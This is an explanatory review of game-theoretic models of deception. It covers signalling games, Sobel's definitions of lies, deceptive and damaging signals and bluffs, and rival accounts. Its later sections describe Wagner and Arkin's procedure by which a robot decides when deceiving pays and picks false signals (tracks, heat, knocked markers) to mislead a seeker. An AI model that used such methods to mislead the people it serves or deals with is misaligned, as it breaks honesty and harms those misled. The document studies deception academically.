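# Game-theoretic models of deception between robots, humans and other agents

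## Games, private information and beliefs

Game-theoretic models of deception describe encounters in which one party knows something that another does not, and can gain by leaving the other with a false belief. The parties may be people, animals, firms or machines. A robot's private information might be its strength, its destination or the state of its battery. The other party watches the robot or reads its transmissions, draws a conclusion and acts on it. The robot's best behaviour depends on what the other party will conclude, and what the other party should conclude depends on how each kind of robot tends to behave, so the two must be worked out together.

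Game theory studies circular problems like this one. In his Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, Harsanyi describes it as a theory of how rational players choose when each must anticipate the others' countermoves. He dates the systematic theory to 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and he names chess and poker among the games that prompted it. Poker is more like the case of a robot that conceals its strength, because poker players see only some of the cards, whereas chess players see the whole board.

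### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

A game has players, each with a set of strategies, and every combination of strategies gives each player a payoff. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. A payoff is a number that ranks the outcome for one player. It represents how much a person values the outcome, and for a robot it can represent the objective its designers programmed. When chance affects the outcome, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability.

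A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a particular choice of strategies by the others. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium need not be unique or good for any player, as two examples in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) show. In one, two players each pick one of two options, and each gets 1 if the choices match and loses 10 if they do not. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and so is a third arrangement in which each player chooses by tossing a coin and has an expected payoff of minus 4.5. In the other example, both players could get 1, but each gets more by switching to their other option, whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium gives both minus 1.

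The coin toss is an instance of a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among definite plans (pure strategies) with fixed probabilities. Some games have no equilibrium without one. Suppose a thief can try a left door, with goods worth 2 behind it, or a right door, with goods worth 1, and a watchman can cover only one of them. The thief gets nothing if he meets the watchman and takes the goods otherwise. The game is zero-sum because the watchman loses exactly what the thief gains. If the watchman always covers the left door, the thief should go right, but then the watchman should cover the right door, and the thief should go left. An equilibrium therefore requires both to randomise. If the watchman covers the left door two times in three, the thief expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 on the left and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 on the right, so he has no reason to prefer either. Likewise, the watchman is indifferent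 when the thief tries the left door one time in three.

In equilibrium, the thief's payoffs determine the watchman's probabilities, and the watchman's payoffs determine the thief's. This follows from Nash's condition that a player in any equilibrium may give positive probability to a pure strategy only if no other pure strategy does better. A player who mixes two plans must therefore find them equally good, and whether they are equally good depends on the probabilities the opponent uses.

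Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) notes that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person zero-sum game, but can differ between equilibria in other games, as it does in the matching game above.

The 1951 paper also solves a simplified poker game for three players, each of whom holds a single card, high or low. In the game's only equilibrium, the third player bets on a low card with probability 0.635 after the other two have passed, while the second player does so with probability only 0.044 after the first has passed. Betting on a poor hand is therefore part of the best available plan against opponents who are also playing well.

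### Types and the opening lottery

Poker players know the rules, the deck and the ranking of hands; the only thing they do not know is which cards the others hold. A person who meets an unfamiliar robot may know less than that. A strong robot and a weak one get different payoffs from the same fight, so a person who does not know the robot's strength does not know which game they are playing.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) thought that games of this sort had resisted analysis because they seem to lead to an infinite regress. A player's choice depends on what he expects the other's payoffs to be, on what he thinks the other expects *his* payoffs to be, on what he thinks the other thinks he expects, and so on. To model this directly, an analyst would need probability distributions over probability distributions, without limit.

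Harsanyi solved this by adding a move at the start of the game, in which a lottery assigns each player a type. The type covers everything private about that player: payoffs, resources, and information about the others. Players learn only their own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery. They now all know the full rules and have missed only part of one earlier move, like card players who can't see each other's hands. In Harsanyi's terms, this turns a game of incomplete information into a game of complete but imperfect information, so the ordinary tools of game theory apply.

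Nobody has to believe that the lottery that assigns types really takes place. Harsanyi offers a second reading, in which each player is drawn at random from a population that contains the various types in known proportions. This reading can be nearly literal for robots if a manufacturer sells two models in the same casing.

The device also covers uncertainty about what players are able to do. In one of Harsanyi's examples, one side in a military engagement does not know how many firearms the other has. An analyst can treat this as ignorance of what the enemy is able to do or of what the enemy's actions would achieve. Both reduce to ignorance of payoffs, because lacking an option is equivalent to having one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. A model can therefore represent the difference between a strong robot and a weak one entirely through payoffs.

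The device requires the players' beliefs to derive from the same lottery, an assumption that Harsanyi makes through most of the work and relaxes only in a later part. The assumption can fail, since a visitor who knows robots from films may well start from different odds than the engineer who built the machine. Where it holds, the prior is the probability that a player gives to each of the other's types before seeing the other do anything. The prior is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

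### The guard-robot game

A robot guards a site. It is strong with probability 0.2 and weak with probability 0.8, and only the robot knows which. When a person or another machine approaches, the robot either advances or stays where it is. The approaching party sees that move and then either retreats or challenges.

Economists call this a signalling game. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the standard form, in which a sender learns its type and sends a signal, which can be a spoken message or any visible act. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and then acts. Both receive payoffs that may depend on the type, the signal and the action. Sobel's leading example, taken from Michael Spence, is a worker whose ability employers cannot observe. The worker acquires education, and the employer sees it and sets a wage. Education can signal ability because abler workers find it easier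 to acquire. Here the robot is the sender, its strength is its type, advancing or staying is its signal, and the approaching party is the receiver.

Advancing takes 1 from a weak robot's payoff, perhaps because it strains a poor motor or gives up a sheltered position, and nothing from a strong robot's. The robot gets 3 if the party retreats. If the party challenges, a strong robot gets 1 and a weak one gets 0. The party gets 0 for retreating, 1 for challenging a weak robot and -2 for challenging a strong one. After the deduction for advancing, the payoffs are as follows, with the robot's first in each pair.

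| Robot's type | Robot's move | Party retreats | Party challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Advance | 3, 0 | 1, −2 |
| Strong | Stay | 3, 0 | 1, −2 |
| Weak | Advance | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Weak | Stay | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Robots of both types do better when the party retreats. The party would like to retreat from strong robots and challenge weak ones, so its choice turns on how likely it thinks strength is. Write p for the probability that it gives to a strong robot at the moment of choosing. A challenge then has an expected payoff of

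p × (−2) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 3p,

and a retreat pays 0. The challenge is the better choice while 1 − 3p is above zero, which means while p is below one third. The party therefore retreats only if it puts the chance of strength at one third or more, and at exactly one third it is indifferent.

The prior is 0.2, which is below that threshold, so a party that learned nothing from the robot's move would challenge and expect to gain 0.4. The robot's move has to raise p to deter the party from challenging.

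### Bayes' rule

The probability that the receiver gives to each type after seeing a signal is the posterior, and Bayes' rule is the formula that leads to it from the prior. For each type, multiply the prior by the probability that a sender of this type would send the signal. Then divide by the sum of those products over all the types:

P(type | signal) = P(type) × P(signal | type) ÷ sum of the same product over every type.

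Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that strong robots always advance and weak ones advance a quarter of the time. Out of 100 robots, 20 are strong and all of them advance; 80 are weak and 20 of those advance. The party that sees a robot advance is looking at one of 40 machines, half of them strong. In the formula,

P(strong | advance) = (0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5.

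The advance raises the party's belief that the robot is strong from 0.2 to 0.5, which is past the threshold. The 60 robots that stay are all weak, so the party's belief that a robot is strong falls to 0 when it stays.

The party's belief changes after an advance only because strong and weak robots advance at different rates. If weak robots advanced as often as strong ones, the party's probability that the robot is strong would stay at 0.2. If weak robots never advanced, it would rise to 1. The party therefore needs some view of the robot's strategy to interpret its move, and, as the table shows, the robot needs some view of how the party will respond before it can choose a strategy.

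### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The solution concept for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Sobel (2019) defines by three conditions in *Lying and Deception in Games*. The sender's strategy must be a best response to the receiver's strategy. The receiver's strategy must be a best response to the receiver's beliefs after each signal. Those beliefs must follow from the prior and the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule wherever possible.

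The behaviour assumed in the last calculation is not an equilibrium. If weak robots advance a quarter of the time, the party's posterior is 0.5 after an advance and 0 after a stay, so it retreats from robots that advance and challenges robots that stay. The party's beliefs and responses meet the equilibrium conditions. However, a weak robot gets 2 by advancing and 0 by staying, so the first condition fails because the robot has no reason to stay three-quarters of the time.

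The words "wherever possible" are needed because Bayes' rule gives no posterior after an action that has probability zero. If robots of both types always advanced, for example, staying would have probability zero, and applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The definition therefore lets the party believe anything about a robot that stays. These beliefs matter even though no robot stays, because a robot considers how the party would respond when deciding whether to stay.

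Perfect Bayesian equilibrium still rules out some plans that Nash equilibrium permits. Suppose the party had a third option, ramming the robot with a truck, which would be ruinous for both sides whatever the robot's type. If the party planned to ram any robot that stays, advancing would be the best choice for both types, so the party would never have to carry out the plan. Nash equilibrium permits this plan, but perfect Bayesian equilibrium does not, because no belief about the robot's strength makes ramming the best response. Sobel makes the same point about sequential equilibrium, a closely related concept.

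Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal, so the receiver can infer the type exactly. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same signal, so the posterior equals the prior. Semi-separating equilibria fall between these, with signals that shift the receiver's belief without revealing the type exactly. One game can have several of these equilibria. In the labour-market example, Sobel constructs a pooling equilibrium in which all workers get the same education because employers would take any other level as a sign of the lowest ability. Employers never see another level, so they never observe anything that would correct this belief. When signals can vary continuously, as years of schooling roughly do, there is typically a continuum of pooling equilibria and another of separating ones. The theory then makes few firm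 predictions unless the analyst restricts what the receiver may believe after a signal that no type sends in equilibrium.

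## What counts as deception in a game

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies what a receiver should believe after each signal, but not whether the sender has deceived anyone. In the earlier example, where strong guard robots always advance and weak ones do so a quarter of the time, a party that sees a robot advance correctly puts the chance that it is strong at 0.5. But if the robot is weak, the party retreats from a fight it would have won. Whether that is deception depends on the definition, and Sobel proposes definitions that distinguish what a sender says, what the receiver comes to believe and what the receiver loses.

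### Lies

Sobel's definition of a lie assumes a shared language, in which some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "my type is one of these". Such a message is true if the sender's type is one of those listed, and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if the sender's type is the only one listed. Suppose a robot's battery, which can be full, low or empty, is low. "My battery is full" is a lie, "my battery is low" is the whole truth, and "my battery is not full" is true but not the whole truth. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie, so the guard robot's advance is not a lie unless robots and visitors share a convention that advancing means "I am strong". A robot that faithfully reports the reading of a broken gauge does not lie either, because the definition depends on what the sender believes.

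Some philosophers add that a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel leaves this out and points to an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. Each feature affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. The four stories people most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

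An observer can identify a lie from the message, its accepted meaning and the sender's type, without knowing whether anyone believed it. To identify deception, the observer also needs a model of how the receiver interprets signals, because the same words can convince one listener but not another. Sobel uses the sender's model, meaning the beliefs that the sender expects each signal to produce.

### Deception as distance from the truth

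For Sobel, a signal is deceptive if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than another available signal would have. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's beliefs after signal m. Then m is deceptive for a sender of type θ if there is another signal n, after which the receiver gives θ some positive probability, such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ.

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a belief that gives θ no probability. The belief after m is therefore a mix of the belief after n and a belief that rules out the true type. Equivalently, the odds of the true type against every rival type are no better after m than after n, and they are worse against at least one rival.

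If a weak guard robot stays, the party is certain that it is weak. If it advances, the party's belief is an equal blend of that certainty and the false certainty that the robot is strong, so p is 0.5 and the advance is deceptive. A strong robot that advances produces the same belief but deceives nobody, because staying would have left the party further from the truth.

Sobel also defines a narrower kind, strong deception, in which the belief after n lies on a straight line between the belief after m and certainty of the truth. The two definitions coincide when there are two types but can differ when there are three. Suppose the robot's battery is low, message n leaves the receiver with a probability of 1/3 for each state, and message m leaves 0.6 for full, 0.2 for low and 0.2 for empty. Message m is deceptive because the belief after it is a mixture of the belief after n, with weight 0.6,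 and certainty that the battery is full, with weight 0.4. It is not strongly deceptive, because moving from the belief after m to the belief after n raises the probability of "empty" as well as that of the truth.

Sobel always compares a signal with the other signals available to the sender. He considers using the prior as the benchmark but rejects it, partly because a signal could then be deceptive without influencing the receiver. Under his definition, a receiver who draws the same conclusion from every signal cannot be deceived. There is also no deception in a separating equilibrium, where every signal reveals the sender's type. A sender with finitely many signals always has at least one that is not deceptive.

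### Damage and bluffs

Deception need not hurt anyone. A doctor may withhold details of a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient pain. Sobel therefore treats harm separately and calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to an action with a higher payoff, given the sender's true type. The weak robot's advance is damaging because the party retreats and gets 0, but would have challenged and got 1 if the robot had stayed.

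One of Sobel's results gives conditions under which deception and damage go together. It covers receivers who have exactly one right action for each type and get zero from any other. If ties between equally good actions break in the receiver's favour, then whenever a message is deceptive, some other message would have served the receiver at least as well. The guard-robot game fits this pattern once 2 is added to both of the party's payoffs against a strong robot, which changes none of the party's choices. The right action then gives a payoff of 2 against a strong robot and 1 against a weak one, and the wrong action always gives 0.

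For receivers with any other payoffs, Sobel needs strong deception to show that a message is damaging. A strongly deceptive message that changes which actions are best for the receiver is damaging whatever the receiver's payoffs, because a receiver who responds optimally never does worse against the true type when their belief moves straight towards the truth. This need not hold when beliefs move in other directions. When sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging, because the sender already picks the message that is best for both.

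Sobel formally defines a charade as behaviour that the sender would have changed if the receiver had known its type, and a bluff as a charade in which the signal is also deceptive. If the other party knew the robot was weak, it would challenge whatever the robot did, so the robot would stay and get 0 rather than advance and get −1. The robot's advance is therefore a charade, and because it deceives, it is also a bluff. Spence's able workers who study only to prove their ability engage in a charade but do not bluff, since employers learn the truth. A lie that has no direct effect on payoffs can never be a bluff in Sobel's sense, because words make no difference to a receiver who already knows the type. The everyday sense of "bluff" is wider and covers any deceptive signal that benefits the sender, including lies of this kind when they are profitable.

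### Rival definitions

Charles Bond and Michael Robinson, writing on the evolution of deception, define it as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. Their definition does not require intention, so it can apply to an insect or a simple machine. Unlike Sobel's, it requires the communication to be false, which presupposes that the signal has a meaning, and to tend to benefit the communicator. It does not require the receiver to end up with a worse belief.

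The philosopher Brian Skyrms instead defines deception by its effect on beliefs. As Fallis and Lewis explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, he calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis keep the requirement that the sender benefits because, when nobody intends to deceive, the benefit explains why a misleading signal recurs rather than being an accident. They drop the requirement that the receiver loses, since people also deceive others with white lies to spare them embarrassment. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects that such definitions count some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

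David Ettinger and Philippe Jehiel, whose model Sobel discusses, treat deception as exploiting another party's mistaken inferences. In their model, the receiver understands the sender's strategy only coarsely and draws a wrong conclusion, from which the sender benefits. On this view, the party that assigns strength a probability of 0.5 after an advance is not deceived, because its inference is correct.

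*Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) studies senders that announce a signalling policy and keep to it. It distinguishes hiding from misinforming by whether the policy is random. In truthful information hiding, each type of sender always sends one message, and at least two types send the same one. In a misinformation policy, some type sends each of two different messages with positive probability, and another type also sends one of them. For example, robots hide their types if weak and strong ones both always advance, but the policy misinforms if weak robots advance only a quarter of the time while strong robots still always advance.

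Basing the distinction on randomisation makes sense because, without it, a message only rules out the types that never send it, so the probability of the true type cannot fall. A randomised policy can lower that probability, as when the weak robot's advance reduces the party's belief that it is weak from 0.8 to 0.5. However, the distinction applies to whole policies rather than single moves, and under this same policy a weak robot that stays reveals its weakness completely. The condition as written also covers robots of both types that choose at random, with the same odds, whether to advance, even though their moves then carry no information.

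### Hard cases

Suppose every robot on the market overstates its lifting capacity by ten kilograms, and every buyer subtracts ten. Each claim is a lie, but no buyer ends up with a false belief. Sobel gives sellers' puffery and inflated letters of recommendation as examples of lies without deception. But discounting a claim does not always prevent deception. If weak and strong guard robots all transmit "I am strong", a party receiving this message keeps its prior belief about the robot's strength. A weak robot still deceives that party, in Sobel's sense, if the party would have believed the message "I am weak".

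A true statement can deceive a listener who expects a lie. If a party believes that strong robots claim to be weak in order to lure it in, and that weak robots claim to be strong, then a weak robot that truthfully transmits "I am weak" will lead the party to conclude that the robot is strong. Had the robot lied, the party would have correctly concluded that it was weak. For Sobel the true message is deceptive, but under Bond and Robinson's definition it is not, because that definition requires a false message. Sobel gives a less contrived example from his work on credibility, in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's tells the truth early on. The receiver, who does not expect honesty from such a sender, becomes more confident that they want the same things, and the sender exploits this later.

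Silence is harder to classify. Under Sobel's definition, if a receiver keeps its prior when it hears nothing, silence is deceptive whenever the sender could have brought the receiver closer to the truth. A weak robot that could display its battery gauge but doesn't would count as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis side with philosophers who call this keeping someone in the dark and reserve "deception" for cases in which beliefs get worse. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, however, which Sobel compares with his own definition, omitting information may be deceptive, but only if it has a material effect on the consumer.

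Artiga and Paternotte (2023) argue in *Deception as Mimicry* that deception, such as camouflage, does not need a signal. On their account, a trait is deceptive if it partly copies something else, the model, and its function is to produce in an observer the same state that the model would, but with false content. A stick insect deceives a bird by looking like a twig. Plain hiding copies nothing, so they do not regard it as mimicry. A robot painted to match a wall therefore deceives on their account, while a robot parked behind the wall does not. A game theorist can bring both robots under Sobel's definition by treating what the observer sees, including an apparently empty yard, as the signal. The observer's belief is then compared with what they would have believed if the robot had been in plain view.

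### Predators that copy mating signals

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the males that approach. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay, gives a numerical example of a similar case. A male enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a male that sees a flash is certain it comes from a mate. The first predator to copy the flash therefore lowers the probability he assigns to a predator from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is present. Once males have adapted, they take a flash to indicate a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A predator's flash then doubles the probability the male assigns to the true state, that a predator is present, from 1/6 to 1/3.

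Fallis and Lewis conclude that the flash, at this equilibrium, is sneaky but neither misleading nor deceptive. They compare it to a game in which a ball lies under one of three cups. When a player turns over an empty cup, the probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The player has only ruled out a false possibility, but Skyrms's definition implies that the player has been misled, because the probability has also risen for the other empty cup. The flash likewise rules out the possibility that the area is empty and leaves a mate twice as likely as a predator.

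Readers of the essay raised two objections in its comments. One reader describes a seeker who knows that an object is equally likely to lie to the north, south, east or west. The seeker meets a witness. Two witnesses in three point towards the object, and the others point directly away. When the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the seeker's probability of north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but its probability of south rises to 2/3, and it walks the wrong way. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between the measures of accuracy that philosophers have proposed, and two of the leading ones give opposite results here. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability of the true state, so it improves. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all states, worsens from 0.75 to about 0.89.

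The other objection concerns how finely one divides the types. Suppose that 98 people in 100 always tell the truth, half of them good and half evil, and the other two are evil liars. When an evil liar claims to be good, the listener's probability of "evil liar" rises from 2% to about 4%, which is closer to the truth. But the listener's probability that the person is evil falls from 51% to about 4%. The same regrouping works for the fireflies. A male that sees a predator's flash becomes better informed about whether a predator is present but worse informed about whether a mate is, since the probability of a mate rises from 1/3 to 2/3. If the male approaches in the hope of a mate, this second error leads to its death.

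Sobel's definition compares the flash with the other signals the predator could give. If mates and predators always flash, darkness convinces the male that the area is empty, so a predator that stayed dark would leave him further from the truth than one that flashed. With the three original types, the copied flash is therefore damaging but not deceptive. It becomes deceptive if the predator could also give a flash that identified it as a predator.

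Other accounts restore the common-sense verdict by giving the flash a meaning of its own. *Propositional content in signalling systems* takes a signal's content to be what it would convey at the nearest separating equilibrium. The essay reports a proposal by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett that the content comes from the part of the game in which sender and receiver have common interests. If either account gives the flash the meaning "a mate is here", the predator's flash is false however well males have adapted. The flash then resembles a lie in Sobel's sense, except that its meaning comes from evolution rather than a shared language. Fallis and Lewis later moved in this direction. *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

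### Can a rational receiver be deceived?

Adapted fireflies and well-informed visitors both respond correctly to a sender known to mislead. A general argument suggests that nobody can deceive such receivers.

1. The receiver knows the prior and the sender's strategy.
2. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
3. Its posteriors, weighted by how often each signal occurs, therefore average to the prior.
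4. So no strategy can push its beliefs in a chosen direction on average, and the sender never misleads it systematically.
5. Deception requires systematically false beliefs, so the sender cannot deceive it.

The third step follows from the first two. By Bayes' rule, P(signal) × P(type | signal) equals P(type) × P(signal | type). Adding this up over all signals gives P(type) on the right, because the probabilities of a type's signals sum to one. Kazıklı and colleagues write the result, known as Bayes plausibility, as

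prior of a type = sum over signals of P(signal) × P(type | signal).

In the guard-robot example, the party sees the robot advance 40% of the time and then assigns a probability of 0.5 to the robot being strong. It sees the robot stay 60% of the time and then assigns a probability of 0. The average is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2, which equals the prior. If weak robots bluffed more often, the party would see more advances, but each would raise that probability less.

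Sobel accepts all of this except the last step. A rational receiver is not deceived on average, but individual senders still deceive it on particular occasions. Out of 100 robots, 20 are weak and advance, and each of these leaves the party less sure that it is weak than if it had stayed. The party knows this but cannot tell which robots they are. If it ignored the robots' moves and challenged every robot, it would earn 80 − 40 = 40 over the 100 encounters, whereas challenging only those that stay earns 60. Sobel also argues that receivers can prefer free messages that sometimes harm them to no communication at all.

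A single signal can also mislead when the receiver's beliefs are compared with the prior. Fallis and Lewis construct an equilibrium with three equally likely states in which a signal lowers the receiver's probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/9, even though the receiver responds optimally to the sender's strategy. They note that a poker player who knows that an opponent bluffs can still fall for a bluff. The argument therefore shows only that a rational receiver cannot be deceived systematically. Its stronger conclusion relies on defining deception as systematic, much as Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani do when they describe false beliefs as incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis.

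Other models produce systematic deception by dropping the first premise. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers know only part of the sender's strategy, and Kartik and his colleagues consider receivers who take messages at face value. Suppose the party wrongly believes that weak robots never advance. It then assigns a probability of 1 to the robot being strong after every advance and 0 otherwise, so the average probability it assigns is 0.4, twice the true share of strong robots. Gregory McWhirter weakens the premise differently. His receivers know how senders behave on average but not how a given sender behaves, so a rogue sender can misuse a signal that others send honestly. Fallis and Lewis reply that deception doesn't require such misuse, since senders who all follow the same strategy can still mislead.

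A wrong prior also makes a visitor's average belief differ from the true share of strong robots, but the robot may not be to blame for the error. Suppose a visitor thinks that half of all guard robots are strong and knows exactly how often weak ones bluff. After a robot advances, this visitor believes it is strong with probability 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. Over many encounters, the visitor's belief that the robot is strong averages 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is above the true share of 0.2 but closer to it than the prior of 0.5.

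## When misleading someone pays

The definitions above classify signals a sender has already chosen. A robot also needs to decide beforehand whether misleading someone is worthwhile and which false signal would do it. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) proposes a procedure for both decisions, using Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. Its running example is a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. The robot must hide, and it can leave muddy tracks leading to a place where it isn't.

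### Dependence and conflict

The procedure begins with an outcome matrix, which lists both parties' payoffs for every pair of actions. Game theorists would call it a payoff table. The term "outcome matrix" comes from interdependence theory, which the social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut developed to describe how two people affect each other's rewards and costs.

In the simplest version of the example, the robot hides in one of two corridors and a seeker has time to search only one. If the seeker finds the robot, the payoffs are (−10, 10), with the robot's payoff first. If the seeker misses it, they are (10, −10).

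| | Robot hides left | Robot hides right |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | −10, 10 | 10, −10 |
| Seeker searches right | 10, −10 | −10, 10 |

Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, describe how a robot can summarise such a matrix with a few numbers. For each party, it first calculates three differences:

- BC, the change in the party's average payoff when it switches its own action.
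- PC, the change in its average payoff when the other party switches.
- JC, the average payoff on one diagonal of the matrix minus the average on the other, which measures how much depends on the combination of actions.

The hiding robot averages 0 whichever corridor it chooses, so its BC is 0. It also averages 0 whichever corridor the seeker searches, so its PC is 0. Its payoff depends only on whether the two choices match. It gets −10 if they match and 10 if they differ, so its JC is −20. The seeker's JC is 20, and its BC and PC are both 0.

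Interdependence, written α, measures how far a party's payoff depends on something other than its own choice:

α = (PC² + JC²) ÷ (BC² + PC² + JC²).

It is 0 for a robot that cleans up a chemical spill while a person rescues victims elsewhere, if neither affects the other's work. Correspondence, written β, measures how far the two parties' interests agree. With R for the robot and S for the other party,

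β = 2 × (BC_R × PC_S + PC_R × BC_S + JC_R × JC_S) ÷ (the sum of all six squared differences).

Each product compares what the same change does for the robot with what it does for the other party. The result runs from −1, when their interests are opposed, to 1, when they coincide. For the two corridors,

α = 400 ÷ 400 = 1, and β = 2 × (−20 × 20) ÷ (400 + 400) = −1.

Wagner and Arkin hold that a situation warrants deception if α is above 0.49 and β is below −0.33. They derive both conditions from Bond and Robinson's definition. They reason that the parties must be in conflict, because otherwise the truth would serve them both, and that a false message can benefit the robot only if its payoff depends on what the other party does. They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, since the robot also needs a signal that will influence the other party in its favour.

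The rule also gives plausible answers in the guard-robot game. For a weak robot, α is 0.9 and β is about −0.55, so both conditions hold. A strong robot has no reason to mislead anyone about its strength. In its case α is 1, but β is also 1 because the approaching party is better off retreating, which is what the robot wants.

### Choosing a false signal

Suppose the robot hides on the left. Searching left is then worth 10 to the seeker and searching right −10. These payoffs are part of what Wagner and Arkin call the true matrix, which the robot knows and the seeker does not. In a signalling game, the robot's location would be called its type. The robot wants the seeker to act on a different matrix, the induced matrix, in which searching right looks better.

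To construct the induced matrix, the robot finds the seeker's action that would hurt the robot most, which here is searching left. It subtracts a constant from the seeker's payoff for that action and adds a constant to the payoffs for the alternatives. With both constants set to 20, the payoff for searching left falls from 10 to −10 and the payoff for searching right rises from −10 to 10. These are the payoffs the seeker would face if the robot were on the right.

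The robot then needs a signal that will make the seeker believe this. It goes through the false signals available to it and predicts the effect of each from a model of the seeker. In the three-corridor version, the signals are heat, sound and tracks, and the robot can place each in any corridor. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which the robot's location causes all three kinds of clue. If heat, sound and tracks all point right, the model gives a probability of 0.931 to the right corridor and 0.0345 to each of the others. Bayes' rule leads to these numbers if the corridors start out equally likely and each clue is three times as likely to appear on the right when the robot is there as when it is elsewhere:

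P(right | all three clues) = 3³ ÷ (3³ + 1 + 1) = 27 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.931.

A seeker with these beliefs expects a payoff of about 8.6 from searching right and −9.3 from searching either of the other corridors. The hider repeats the prediction for each signal and sends the signal whose predicted matrix is closest to the induced matrix. Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness over all the cells. They then switched to comparing the seeker's average payoff for each action, because the hider only needs the seeker to pick the wrong corridor.

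To mislead a seeker, the robot needs to know something about it. False heat, for example, only works on a seeker with an infrared sensor. Wagner and Arkin argue that this knowledge can be implicit, as it is in camouflage. A grasshopper coloured like moss knows nothing about birds, but its colouring works against observers that rely on colour vision and would not hide it from an infrared camera.

### Three tests

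Wagner and Arkin first tested the rule for when to deceive by having two simulated agents choose actions in 1,000 two-by-two matrices with random payoffs. In one version of the test, nobody deceived. In another, whenever the matrix met the rule's conditions for deception, the deceiver replaced it with an induced matrix and the other agent chose from that. In a third, the replacement worked only 80% of the time. The rule's conditions held in 19.1% of the matrices, and the deceiver earned significantly more on average in both deceptive versions than in the honest one.

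The deceptive agent's gain over the honest one came from only 191 encounters, which suggests that a robot need not deceive often to benefit. But the simulation assumes that the other agent believes the induced matrix, either always or four times in five, and that inducing it does not reduce the robot's payoff. The honest agent could not deceive, so the comparison measures the value of being able to deceive. Measuring the value of the rule for choosing when to deceive would require a comparison with an agent that deceived on other occasions, such as in 191 matrices drawn at random.

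The second test used simulated hide-and-seek with three corridors to study the choice of signal. The hider chose a corridor at random and planted a false clue. There were eight types of seeker, one for each possible combination of infrared, hearing and vision, including none. Before hiding, the hider could ask the seeker up to three yes-or-no questions about its sensors, which the seeker always answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked nothing and in 95% when it asked all three questions.

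A hider that plants no clues at all escapes a random search two times in three, so even the least informed hider did better than that. Most of the improvement follows from matching clues to sensors. Suppose that a seeker always believes a clue it can detect and otherwise searches at random. A clue chosen blindly reaches half the seekers, so the hider should escape with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 83%.

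A hider that knows the seeker's sensors fails to reach only the one type in eight that has none, so it should escape with probability

7/8 + 1/8 × 2/3 ≈ 96%.

The third question should add nothing, because a hider that has heard "no" twice will try the remaining clue anyway. The measured rates are close to these predictions, with reported margins of 5 and 3 percentage points. Wagner and Arkin mention thirty runs for each number of questions, but margins that narrow would need roughly 240 games each, which is thirty with every type of seeker. Either way, the result supports their claim that knowledge of the other party helps a deceiver, in this case knowledge of which clues the seeker can detect.

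The third test used real robots, small wheeled Rovios. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot driving to a hiding place tended to knock some over. The hider and seeker each made ten practice trips to every hiding place and recorded which markers fell. The hider could then drive towards one hiding place, knock over markers that would suggest it had gone there, and turn off to another.

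In the seeker's own practice, the probability that only the red marker fell was 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.03 on trips to the left and 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 on trips to the centre. Red never fell on trips to the right. When the seeker finds only red down, it therefore gives the centre a probability of 0.45 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.94 and searches there. The hider had knocked red over on every practice trip to the centre, so by its own records, too, a fallen red marker was a good signal to leave when hiding elsewhere.

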